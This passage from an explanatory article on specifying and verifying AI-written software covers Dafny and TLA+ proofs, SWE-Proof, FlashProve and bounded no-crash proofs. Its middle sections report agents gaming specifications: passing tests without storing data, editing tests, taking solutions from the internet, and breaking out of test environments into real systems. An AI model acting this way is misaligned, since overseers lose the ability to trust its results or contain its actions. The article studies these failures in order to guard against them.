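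Vempaty and colleagues also built the name check into their own system's loop, which sends back any component that fails it. An audit before launch had found that about 27 percent of the components Dafny accepted would fail the check. With the check in place, every proof refers to the specification, but 11.48 percent of the fully verified programs (124 of 1,080) still failed hidden tests on one collection of Rust exercises, and 14.82 percent (229 of 1,545) did on another. The obvious explanation is a specification that leaves something out, but a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, would produce the same failures.

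In the second collection, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed the collection's full set of checks, which try the precondition and postcondition on known cases. So many of the programs apparently had correct code but a wrong specification, and their proofs added little to what the tests had already established.

A team can add simple rules to the loop, such as rejecting any function without a postcondition and rejecting anything that makes the verifier accept a step without proof. Dafny has attributes that have this effect, and Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The team still needs the checks in the previous section to find out whether the postcondition matches what people wanted.

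### When the proof is about a model of the code

Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a toolkit for building AI agents into Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call the experiment good news, but point out that Claude's translation is an interpretation of the code. If the translation omits an error path, every proof about it can still succeed. A bug is easy to confirm in the real program, but a proof that there are no bugs is only as reliable as the translation's conformance, or how closely it matches what the real software does.

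In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, one team describes how it noticed this problem. It asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a program that keeps a shared record on several servers using the Raft algorithm. The result had valid syntax, and the model checker TLC could run it. But it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

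*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that came out of this work, tests whether a language model can write a TLA+ model of a system from its source code. It covers eleven systems, from a simple lock to programs that keep many servers in agreement. Each TLA+ model is scored on its syntax, whether TLC can run it, its conformance to the code, and whether it satisfies invariants the real system should satisfy. By May 2026, leading language models had near-perfect scores for syntax but averaged about 46 percent for conformance and 41 percent for invariants. Scores for invariants ranged from 16 percent for the weakest language model to 81 percent for Gemini 3.1.

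The SIGOPS article takes two mistakes from a model that Claude Sonnet wrote of ZooKeeper, a program whose servers elect a leader by voting:

- **Old votes stay in the model.** The real code keeps one vote per server, so a new vote overwrites the old one. Claude's model kept both, as many textbook examples do. The model can then count votes that no longer exist and reach states that the real system never enters.
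- **The model ignores messages from a later round.** When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves itself to round 2 and then processes the message. Claude's model required the message's round to be no later than the server's own, so it left out a step that happens in every election.

Extra states can make the model checker report failures that can't occur. *Specula* filters out these false alarms by replaying each reported failure on the real code. Missing states are more dangerous, because the checker never explores what follows from them, so any failure there is never reported or replayed.

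#### Checking recorded runs

SysMoBench finds both kinds of mistake by comparing the model with recorded runs. Somebody adds logging to the real program, runs it, and cuts the log into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then tries to reproduce each step in the model. For the bank transfer of 30 modelled earlier, suppose the real code has started to deduct a fee of 1 from some deposits:

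| State before | Action | State after | Can the model do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100, b = 50 | Withdraw | a = 70, b = 50 | Yes |
| a = 70, b = 50 | Deposit | a = 70, b = 79 | No, it requires b = 80 |

The result identifies the exact action that differs, which is much more useful to an agent in a loop than a single score. The result also depends on what happened during the recording. If nobody in the recorded runs paid the fee, both steps match and the model looks perfect. In one run of SysMoBench, one of a lock's actions was missing from the recorded log, so that action couldn't be checked. A simplified model can also lose information. For example, a model that keeps only a log's length and last entry can't reproduce a step that depends on an entry in the middle.

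The 46 percent figure is for language models working without specialised tools. The SIGOPS article reports that Specula, an agent system from the same team, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks, which cover eleven systems. A full score still covers only recorded steps. Adding a new system took the researchers about four days, most of which they spent on the logging.

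#### Translating mechanically or running both

Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have an ordinary program translate the code, following precise rules for what each construct in the language means. Researchers can prove such a translator correct once for all programs, as they did for the C compiler CompCert. Even without that proof, mechanical translation is easier to repair, because correcting a faulty rule fixes the translation of every program that uses it, whereas a correction to Claude's output fixes only that output. Lorica gives a current example from Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, where a tool called Aeneas turns Rust code into a form that Lean can analyse, and AI helps with the proofs.

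Some teams can avoid the separate model by using Dafny or Verus, which check the program's own source code. The result still depends on the compiler and the rest of the trusted base being correct.

If an AI has already written the translation, a team can run it and the original on the same generated inputs and compare the results, much as Bornholt and colleagues did with ShardStore and its reference models. This finds many translation mistakes with little effort, but it doesn't prove the two equivalent. The comparison suits code that turns an input into an output. If a protocol model deliberately leaves out most of what the program computes, the team instead needs recorded runs or an argument that the model covers every relevant behaviour of the code.

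### Proofs for real software issues

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to use proof in ordinary maintenance work. They started from 500 real issues in popular Python projects, each with a human-written fix and hidden tests. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires that no point lie outside the box around the plot and that each side of the box touch an outermost point.

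The proof covers a version of the fix written in a language the verifier can handle. The researchers wrote axioms for functions that the fix calls but doesn't change. These are short statements of what each function does, which the proof assumes are true. They tested every axiom by running the real function on many inputs. They also required the old, faulty code to fail verification, since a specification that accepts the bug is no use. Then they compared the verified version with the real repaired function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of their three verifiers, that comparison runs a Python translation written by an AI agent, which they consider the weakest part of the process.

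They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 issues under different conditions. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verifiers.

| What Claude had besides the issue and the code | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and a further check | The further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 58.2% | AI auditors search for inputs where the patch differs from the human fix |
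| A formal specification it had to write itself | 84.8% | 84.7% | Proof against its own specification |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof against that specification |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | The same audit as in the first row |

Without a specification, 425 patches passed the hidden tests, but the auditors found that 134 of them, nearly a third, differed from the human fix. (Ma and colleagues say about a quarter because they divide by all 500 issues.) Some of those patches may be acceptable alternatives, since an issue written in plain language doesn't specify everything. Even so, a patch that passes every hidden test is clearly less certain to be right than it seems.

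Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close this gap, because hardly any patches fail the proof after passing the tests, but the table doesn't quite support that. Claude's own specifications also rejected hardly any patches, and the researchers' audit found that only 56 percent of the specifications Claude wrote without help were good enough. A low rejection rate can therefore mean that the patches are correct or that the specification is lenient. The English specification also faced a different and possibly harsher test.

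Having a correct specification helped much more clearly, raising the pass rate on the hidden tests by about ten points. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but telling Claude only this brought the rate to just 88.2 percent. The English version helped at least as much as the formal one, so the gain seems to come from the information in the specification rather than the notation. The advantage of the formal version is that a machine can check it for every input.

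Claude's own specifications mostly failed because they covered too little. A real fix often changes several functions, and Claude would describe some of them correctly and leave the others out.

### When the agent passes without doing the job

Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from their own research, first reported in *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026). They had an AI agent speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the users' data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each one instead of storing it.

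Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought of it. The benchmark also used values that a program could recalculate, unlike real data. Unpredictable values would have exposed this trick at once. They wouldn't have exposed a database that holds everything in memory and loses it when the power fails, unless someone had also required the data to survive. Krentsel and colleagues would therefore change both the requirement and the benchmark.

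Reward hacking occurs when a search settles on a program that scores well through behaviour nobody wanted. It doesn't require intent to deceive. An agent that tries thousands of variants and keeps the fastest one that passes will tend to find unwanted behaviour that the tests allow.

Formal verification doesn't protect a claim about speed from the same problem. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses GenDB-V, a system from Cornell in which AI agents write database engines and a verifier checks them. Code written for individual queries ran 22 to 61 times faster than established engines. The database researcher Thomas Neumann traced most of the speedup to data that the engine prepares in advance for each query. Some of the code also relied on the way the benchmark's generator numbers its rows. The answers are correct on any database, but a company with different data shouldn't expect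 the same speed.

#### How often agents do this

Published rates of specification gaming vary with the task and the opportunity for gaming. tianpan.co's *Specification Gaming in Production AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of difficult engineering tasks in which 30.4 percent of agent runs scored well without doing the work properly. Models have changed a great deal since, and the figure doesn't apply to everyday programming.

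One way to measure cheating is to set tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so that any pass is evidence of it. ImpossibleBench does this by altering existing programming tasks. *Truthgate* (2026), which builds on it, reports that leading models often pass these tasks, especially in large repositories, and sometimes do so by changing the tests. Such tasks probably exaggerate how often agents cheat in everyday work, because an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat.

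Hidden tests can be used to measure reward hacking on solvable tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) hides a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent, and lets the agent edit the remaining test files. *SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 long projects, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. This can slightly overstate reward hacking, because a program written without gaming the tests can also fail when features interact.

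Instructions alone don't reliably restrict what an agent does. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways agents game programming tasks, such as changing the expected results or writing code that works only for the visible tests. In one case, an agent acknowledged a rule against modifying the tests, then created a new file in the test folder to reproduce a bug. The file may well have been harmless, but the rule didn't stop the agent from writing to that folder.

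### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

Truthgate points out that common benchmarks run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls. Many companies do the same. It is safer to take only the program code from the agent and combine it, in a clean environment, with the team's own copies of the tests and the specification.

For a proof, the protected copy must include the preconditions, the axioms and every definition that the theorem uses. An agent that can redefine "balance" can change what the theorem means without editing its text. The agent should still be free to write the proof and any intermediate steps, because the verifier checks those.

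#### Read-only files and restricted access

Making tests and specifications read-only reliably prevents an agent from cheating by editing them. It doesn't prevent the agent from writing code that fits only the visible tests, or from getting the answers elsewhere. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) tested models on 20 new features for a web application. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 37 percent, which would have put it in second place. The researchers then discovered that it had obtained the application's source code from the internet by a route they had accidentally left open. After they closed that route and locked down the environment, it solved 17 percent.

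This result covers one model on one benchmark, but more than half of the model's apparent success disappeared. The restriction also needs testing. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and entered the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for a benchmark's solutions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached other organisations' real systems because somebody had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A team should try to reach outside systems from the agent's environment before relying on its isolation.

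#### Hidden tests

Hidden tests catch mistakes that other checks miss. In the study by Vempaty and colleagues, 353 programs with complete proofs failed hidden tests. But if the agent learns that a hidden test failed and gets another attempt, the test is no longer hidden, because the agent is now optimizing for it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the final evaluation use inputs and evidence that nobody used during development, and Lorica gives similar advice in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (2026). When a hidden test reveals a fault, the team can tell the agent which requirement the program broke and then write a new hidden test for the next round.

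Property-based tests make it easy to check the software on inputs the agent hasn't seen, because they can generate different inputs every time. For example, the agent can safely read the rule that no transfer changes the total of all balances, because the test generates the transfer amounts only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't prepare for them.

The requirements should stay visible to the agent. If a hidden test checks an unstated requirement, an honest agent can fail by guessing wrong, so a failure is weak evidence of cheating. When OpenAI screened the issues that later became the basis of SWE-Proof, it removed those with vague descriptions and those whose tests rejected valid fixes. Passing hidden tests also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. The 134 patches that Ma and colleagues' auditors questioned had passed all their hidden tests.

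#### Separate authorship

A specification written by something other than the coding agent can help a lot, as the ten-point gain in SWE-Proof shows. Those specifications were also written by an AI agent, which did better because it had seen the human fix and the hidden tests, and the coding agent had not. Another agent given only the same vague issue would probably omit many of the same things.

Krentsel and colleagues point out that extra reviewers share this limitation if they read only the same requirements, though a good reviewer might well have noticed a database that stored nothing. Whoever writes the specification should have a source of information the coding agent lacks, such as a published standard, records of how the old system behaved, or access to the person who made the request.

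#### A way to report an impossible requirement

Protecting the specification from changes creates a problem when the specification is wrong. Version 3 of the transfer contract required an account's balance to be both 70 and 130 after a self-transfer. An agent that must satisfy this contract and can't change it has no honest way to pass. It has the same problem with a test whose expected answer is wrong.

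The agent therefore needs permission to stop and report the conflict, and a team that scores its agents should count a correct report as a success. Krentsel and colleagues propose a related rule for test environments, that an agent must stop and ask when it finds something that contradicts its instructions. For the self-transfer, a useful report would give the input, the two results the contract requires, and the lines that require them. Someone at the bank can then decide what a self-transfer should do, and the agent can resume work with a contract that a program can meet.

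## Specifying a system with a trained model inside it

Suppose the bank adds an assistant to its app. A customer types "pay my rent", a language model identifies the landlord and the amount due, and the assistant calls `transfer`. The contract for `transfer` still holds, but it only requires the money to reach the account the assistant chose, so it doesn't protect the customer if the assistant chose the wrong landlord.

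A team should specify three parts of such a system separately, because they need different kinds of evidence:

- **The ordinary software around the model** runs the model, turns its output into text and passes requests between servers. It is normal code, so all the earlier methods apply.
- **The actions the system may take** include payments, emails and database queries. Ordinary code can block a forbidden action whatever the model proposes.
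- **The model's own judgement** settles what "my rent" means, and the team has to measure how often the model gets this wrong.

### The software around the model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and ordinary code then picks a token. To save time, that code may first narrow the choice to the k most probable tokens, an operation called top-k.

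In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of this code, which then excluded the most probable token from the choice for some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the fault to 2024. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but on Google's TPU chips the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Two operations could then pick different tokens as the most probable, and the code sometimes dropped the token that really was the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. The August rewrite fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. The code used a fast, approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

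The specification that this code violated is short. If the tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and k is 2, exact top-k must keep A and B. The approximate version may keep A and C, but it must never lose A:

```
assert len(kept) == k
assert max(p[t] for t in kept) == max(p.values())
```

Testing this requires no knowledge of language or of the model. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes tests generated from a high-level specification of top-k, without using Anthropic's code for reproducing the bug. Such faults are hard to find because they are rare. Random testing needs about a million tests, on average, to hit a fault that affects one input in a million. Theorem Labs combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which computes in advance whatever depends only on inputs that are already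 fixed. The computing needed then grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so a fault ten times rarer adds a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it by ten.

Theorem Labs already knew that top-k had failed when it chose it as its example. A team without that knowledge would still have had a good chance of picking top-k if it had listed the components every answer passes through, and few of those components have a specification as simple as top-k's.

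The test also has to run on the same hardware and under the same conditions as the deployed system. Anthropic's code for reproducing the bug gave correct results on a CPU. On TPUs, the bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were enabled. A proof about the source code would have missed the bug because the fault was in the compiler, which is part of the trusted base.

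Anthropic's evaluations of answer quality also missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Testing a model's judgement is therefore a poor way to find faults in the code around it. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which was no longer too slow to use. The same postmortem describes a fault that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. A machine can also check that each request goes to a server configured for its length, without judging any answers.

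### Proving which model answered

The bank may rent its model from another company, which could substitute a cheaper one without telling the bank. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is cryptographic data that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

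Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the cost for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
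| Sending a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 21 seconds on one processor thread |

One H100, a data-centre GPU, processes about 110 tokens per second. FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24, so a batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes. This is practical for occasional audits but not for every message to a bank.

The proof also doesn't fully establish that the model wrote a given reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, points out that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the most probable one after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among tokens, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as a complete, shorter reply.

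The model in the proof also differs from the one companies normally serve. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, so FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. This version's most probable token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

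Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that an honest provider serving the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Song instead leaves the serving software unchanged and checks randomly chosen pieces of the original calculation. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks catch at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens are wrong. They catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but one that replaced 49 percent of the tokens in every reply could still pass. Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the length, and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters. Its proofs leak information about the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are public.

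FlashProve's designers proved the protocol correct in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

FlashProve can prove that Llama 4 Maverick chose a particular landlord, even if the choice was wrong. The proof is useful to someone who has measured how often that model makes mistakes, because the measurement applies only if the provider serves the same model.

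### Rules about what the system may do

The simplest rule about actions applies to one action at a time. For example, ordinary code between the model and `transfer` could prompt the customer to confirm any payment above 1,000.

Now suppose a fake invoice persuades the assistant to send a thief 2,700 in three payments of 900. Each payment is below 1,000, so the bank needs a second rule, that unconfirmed payments may not exceed 2,000 in total on any day:

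| Payment | At most 1,000? | Total for the day | Total at most 2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Yes | 900 | Yes |
| 900 | Yes | 1,800 | Yes |
| 900 | Yes | 2,700 | No |

A check that examines each payment separately approves all three. To stop the last one, the checker must store the total and compare and update it in a single step, like the balance check for overlapping transfers.

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) calls the record of steps a trace and proves that individually permitted steps can form a forbidden trace. For example, if a policy allows at most five queries to a protected database within a period, six queries violate it even if each one is authorized. Other rules concern the order of steps, such as approval before payment, or what happens to data. An assistant may be allowed to read a customer's file and send emails, but not to email the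 file to a stranger.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose that an agent submit its whole plan before doing anything. A separate checker, which they call a Permissibility Machine, then issues a certificate, rejects the plan or passes it to somebody else, such as a human reviewer. If Π is the policy and L(Π) the set of traces it permits, their safety theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The checker certifies only traces in L(Π).
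- The system executes only certified traces.

It follows that the system executes only traces in L(Π). The proof is easy because the theorem assumes that someone has already done the difficult work of writing a policy that forbids the right things and building a checker that never certifies a bad plan. Liu Yanglet and colleagues also propose measuring how many acceptable plans the checker rejects.

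A plan can also go wrong after approval, for instance if the landlord's account number changes before the payment. Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore add the condition that the steps the system takes must match the certified plan. If they don't, the system must stop, reverse what it has done or ask for help before it does anything irreversible.

Runtime proof of execution, a related idea, lets an auditor check a run afterwards. The system records the rules in force, every decision and every action in a log with cryptographically linked entries, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. It also keeps enough information to replay the run. If the bank gives the assistant its own password for the payment system, the assistant can bypass both the check and the log, so only the component that enforces the rules should hold that password.

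### Approving a program before it runs

Some agents write programs and run them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no inspector who checks each program once, before it runs, can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. A fixed set of rules that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would also settle whether any given computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

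How much an inspector can establish depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can finite evidence always expose a violation? | Can it clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes, run the program until it does so | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No, because one report may be shorter, and nobody can tell whether it has ended or is merely slow | No |
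| Eventually answer every request | No, because the answer may still come | No |

A time limit makes all three rules checkable, but for some programs, a checker that is always correct must take almost as long as running the program for the full time allowed. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that this obstacle seldom arises by chance. It matters mainly when the program's author may be trying to get past the checker.

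The theorem leaves two practical options. The bank can use an inspector that refuses programs it can't analyze, including some safe ones, as long as it admits every program it must admit. For example, the inspector could admit only programs assembled from templates the bank has already checked. Or the bank can run the program and check each action as the program attempts it, as with payments. This check doesn't have to predict anything, because it blocks forbidden actions when they are attempted. It works only for prohibitions. A check can't block a failure to answer, though a ten-second deadline makes the failure visible.

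### Measuring the model's judgement

A rule such as "never give harmful advice" can't go into the checker like a payment limit, because nobody has a complete definition of "harmful". Knowing the symptoms of a poison can help a nurse or a poisoner, and a genuine photograph can mislead when somebody presents it out of context. The harm depends on what the reader does next, which happens outside the system and after any check has finished. People also disagree about which effects count as harm. "Helpful" is also hard to define, since two customers can send the same message and want different things. A team can write rules against clear cases, but a model can satisfy every such rule and still give terrible advice.

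A team can specify a maximum error rate. For the assistant, the requirement might be that it chooses the wrong payee for at most 1 percent of rent requests. The team runs the assistant on 1,000 past requests for which customers have confirmed the right payee and counts the mistakes. If it finds five, the measured rate is 0.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The test hasn't yet shown that the assistant meets the requirement, so the team needs more cases.

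A system that passes every test can still fail in use. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose agent can read donors' records and has passed 10,000 tests without leaking any. This is evidence that nobody saw a leak in those tests, which is much weaker than showing that the agent can't leak. If the agent leaks on a fraction p of requests, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 tests, this falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore make a higher rate unlikely, but an agent that handled a million requests a day could still leak about 300 times a day.

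This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that somebody would have noticed every leak. An attacker breaks the first assumption by searching for a request that causes a leak, so an error rate for ordinary customers gives little information about attacks. The team should also report how often the agent refuses legitimate requests.

Rules about actions can then limit the harm from the remaining mistakes. If the assistant must ask for confirmation before it pays anyone for the first time, a wrong guess about the landlord will often only briefly annoy the customer.

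### Can a proof cover harm in the physical world?

Some researchers want stronger assurance than error rates provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system stays within the specification according to the world model. For example, before a DNA synthesis machine made a sequence, the verifier would have to show that the risk of harmful uses was below a cautious limit.

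Critics accept the logic of such proofs but doubt that the world model is accurate. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that certain bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Developers of self-driving cars also verify parts of their software without being able to prove that a car won't crash.

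Harm from DNA is even harder to model, because the effect of a new virus depends on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the body at the start. Proving that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation would require a model of everybody who might read it.

Supporters reply that this attacks the most ambitious version of the idea. Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Proving either requires a model of the machine, not of the human body. The narrower claim is also weaker, since a synthesizer that can't make any pathogen on a list may still make one that nobody has described.

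Since 2024 AI has made proofs far easier to produce, as the verified xv6 kernel showed, so the difficulty of proving things is now a weaker objection to the proposal. The objection about world models has weakened much less, because making a proof easier to produce doesn't make it more useful if its model is wrong. The proposal looks sound for systems that affect the world through a narrow channel that engineers can describe and measure, provided they record what they assume about everything beyond it. For an open-ended assistant, nobody has a world model good enough to support a guarantee against harm in general.

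### What NIST's proof implies

NIST, the US standards institute, announced in June 2026 that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are safeguards meant to stop an AI system from producing prohibited content. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) covers several kinds, including filters on training data and programs that run alongside the model.

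The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that a consistent, finite set of axioms for arithmetic always leaves some true statement unprovable, and that adding that statement as an axiom leaves another. Vassilev's version replaces the axioms with guardrails. A developer who adds a guardrail against a newly discovered prompt will still have another prompt to guard against.

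So no team should specify that its assistant "can't be tricked" and expect a fixed set of filters to achieve it. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find one, how long an attacker would have to search, or how often ordinary customers would run into trouble. Some guardrails are still much better than others. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make an attack take more resources than attackers have.

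The bank's payment limits are also still useful despite this result. A prompt may well cause the assistant to propose a payment of 5,000 to a thief, but the code that enforces the limit compares 5,000 with 1,000 and doesn't use the prompt as input. The same prompt could cause the assistant to pay the thief 900, which the rules allow. If the bank has implemented the daily limit correctly, the thief can take at most 2,000 a day without the customer's confirmation.

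## Stating the conditions under which a proof holds

Suppose developers want to prove that a function that reads network packets never accesses memory outside its buffers. They use CBMC, a verifier for C programs, and write a test harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the function. The harness passes the function an arbitrary packet of up to 1,024 bytes, and CBMC finds no errors. *Proof assumptions*, a page of the CBMC manual, warns against concluding that the function is memory safe. CBMC has shown this only for packets of up to 1,024 bytes, and a packet of 1,025 bytes may still crash the function.

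The manual uses the term "proof assumption" for anything that limits a proved statement in this way. A line such as `assume(size < 100)` is easy to notice. Other assumptions hide in code that looks harmless:

- If the harness creates a record that holds a size and a buffer of exactly that size, the proof assumes that the two always agree. An attacker who sends such a record could give the size as 1,000 and supply 10 bytes.
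- When CBMC can't find a function's code, it prints a warning and assumes that the function changes nothing and may return any value. That is a convenient way to model a random number generator, but almost every other C function changes something.
- Code that generates cryptographic keys may be too complex for CBMC, so developers replace it with a short function that fills both keys with arbitrary data. The replacement covers every key the real code could produce. It also assumes that the caller supplied valid memory for the keys, unless the developers make it check.

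The manual suggests that communicating these assumptions clearly and accurately may be the hardest part of a proof.

### The fields of a proof envelope

A proof envelope is the exact claim proved, together with everything that limits it. It has six fields:

- The exact theorem, including the version of the program it is about.
- The admitted inputs, such as packets of up to 1,024 bytes.
- The permitted uses, meaning which operations a caller may perform, in what order and from what starting state.
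- The environment model, which is how the proof represents the processor, the operating system and anything else outside the program.
- The assumptions, which are further facts that the proof takes for granted, such as a missing function having no side effects.
- The trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it says but that the proof does not check, such as the verifier itself.

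"Proof envelope" is not a settled term. People who write proofs usually say "proof assumptions", the term used in CBMC's manual, or "trusted computing base". The fields overlap, since a limit on packet size could go under inputs or assumptions. It doesn't much matter where a condition goes, as long as someone who wants to rely on the proof can find it.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem Labs, the company that generated tests for the top-k bug, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as evidence that verification has become practical for ordinary projects.

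The team used existing fuzz harnesses instead of asking the libraries' developers for specifications. A fuzz harness feeds a library many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such harnesses continuously for many open-source projects. A fuzz test that finds no crash shows only that none of the inputs tried so far crashed the library. The team turned each harness into a theorem that no input can crash the library, within certain limits.

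Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when it accesses memory wrongly or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
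3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The sanitizers are essential because, without them, the theorem would still be true even if a program read the wrong memory, continued with whatever it found there and exited normally.

The fourth step lets Claude cheat by patching the library to reject every input, since such a library never crashes. The scoring therefore penalizes patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The team also logged and audited every patch.

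The procedure produced proofs for 239 entry points, each of which is where one harness calls into a library. Each theorem is about a harness, and a library may have many functions that no harness calls, so EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sensibly gives the number of entry points in its headline.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, gives the total as about 180 million lines and the size of a typical program as 18,000 machine instructions, which works out at 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, because Rocq's kernel checks them. People do have to read the theorem and know its conditions:

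| Field | The Anthropic–Theorem proofs |
|---|---|
| Exact theorem | The program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion |
| Admitted inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB |
| Permitted uses | The calls that the harness makes, in the order in which it makes them |
| Environment model | A RISC-V processor and a Linux process with a single thread, for every response of the modelled operating system and every memory layout |
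| Assumptions | The real processor and operating system behave as the models describe |
| Trusted base | The harness and the wording of the theorem; the two models; Rocq's proof checker and the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on |

The team can raise the 64 MB limit, which is a setting, but then has to generate the theorem and prove it again. Even with the limit, the theorem covers far more than fuzzing can. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger. A fuzzer is unlikely to find those. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in the libexpat library.

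Some of the theorems establish more than the absence of crashes. For example, a harness might compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that decompression returns the original data.

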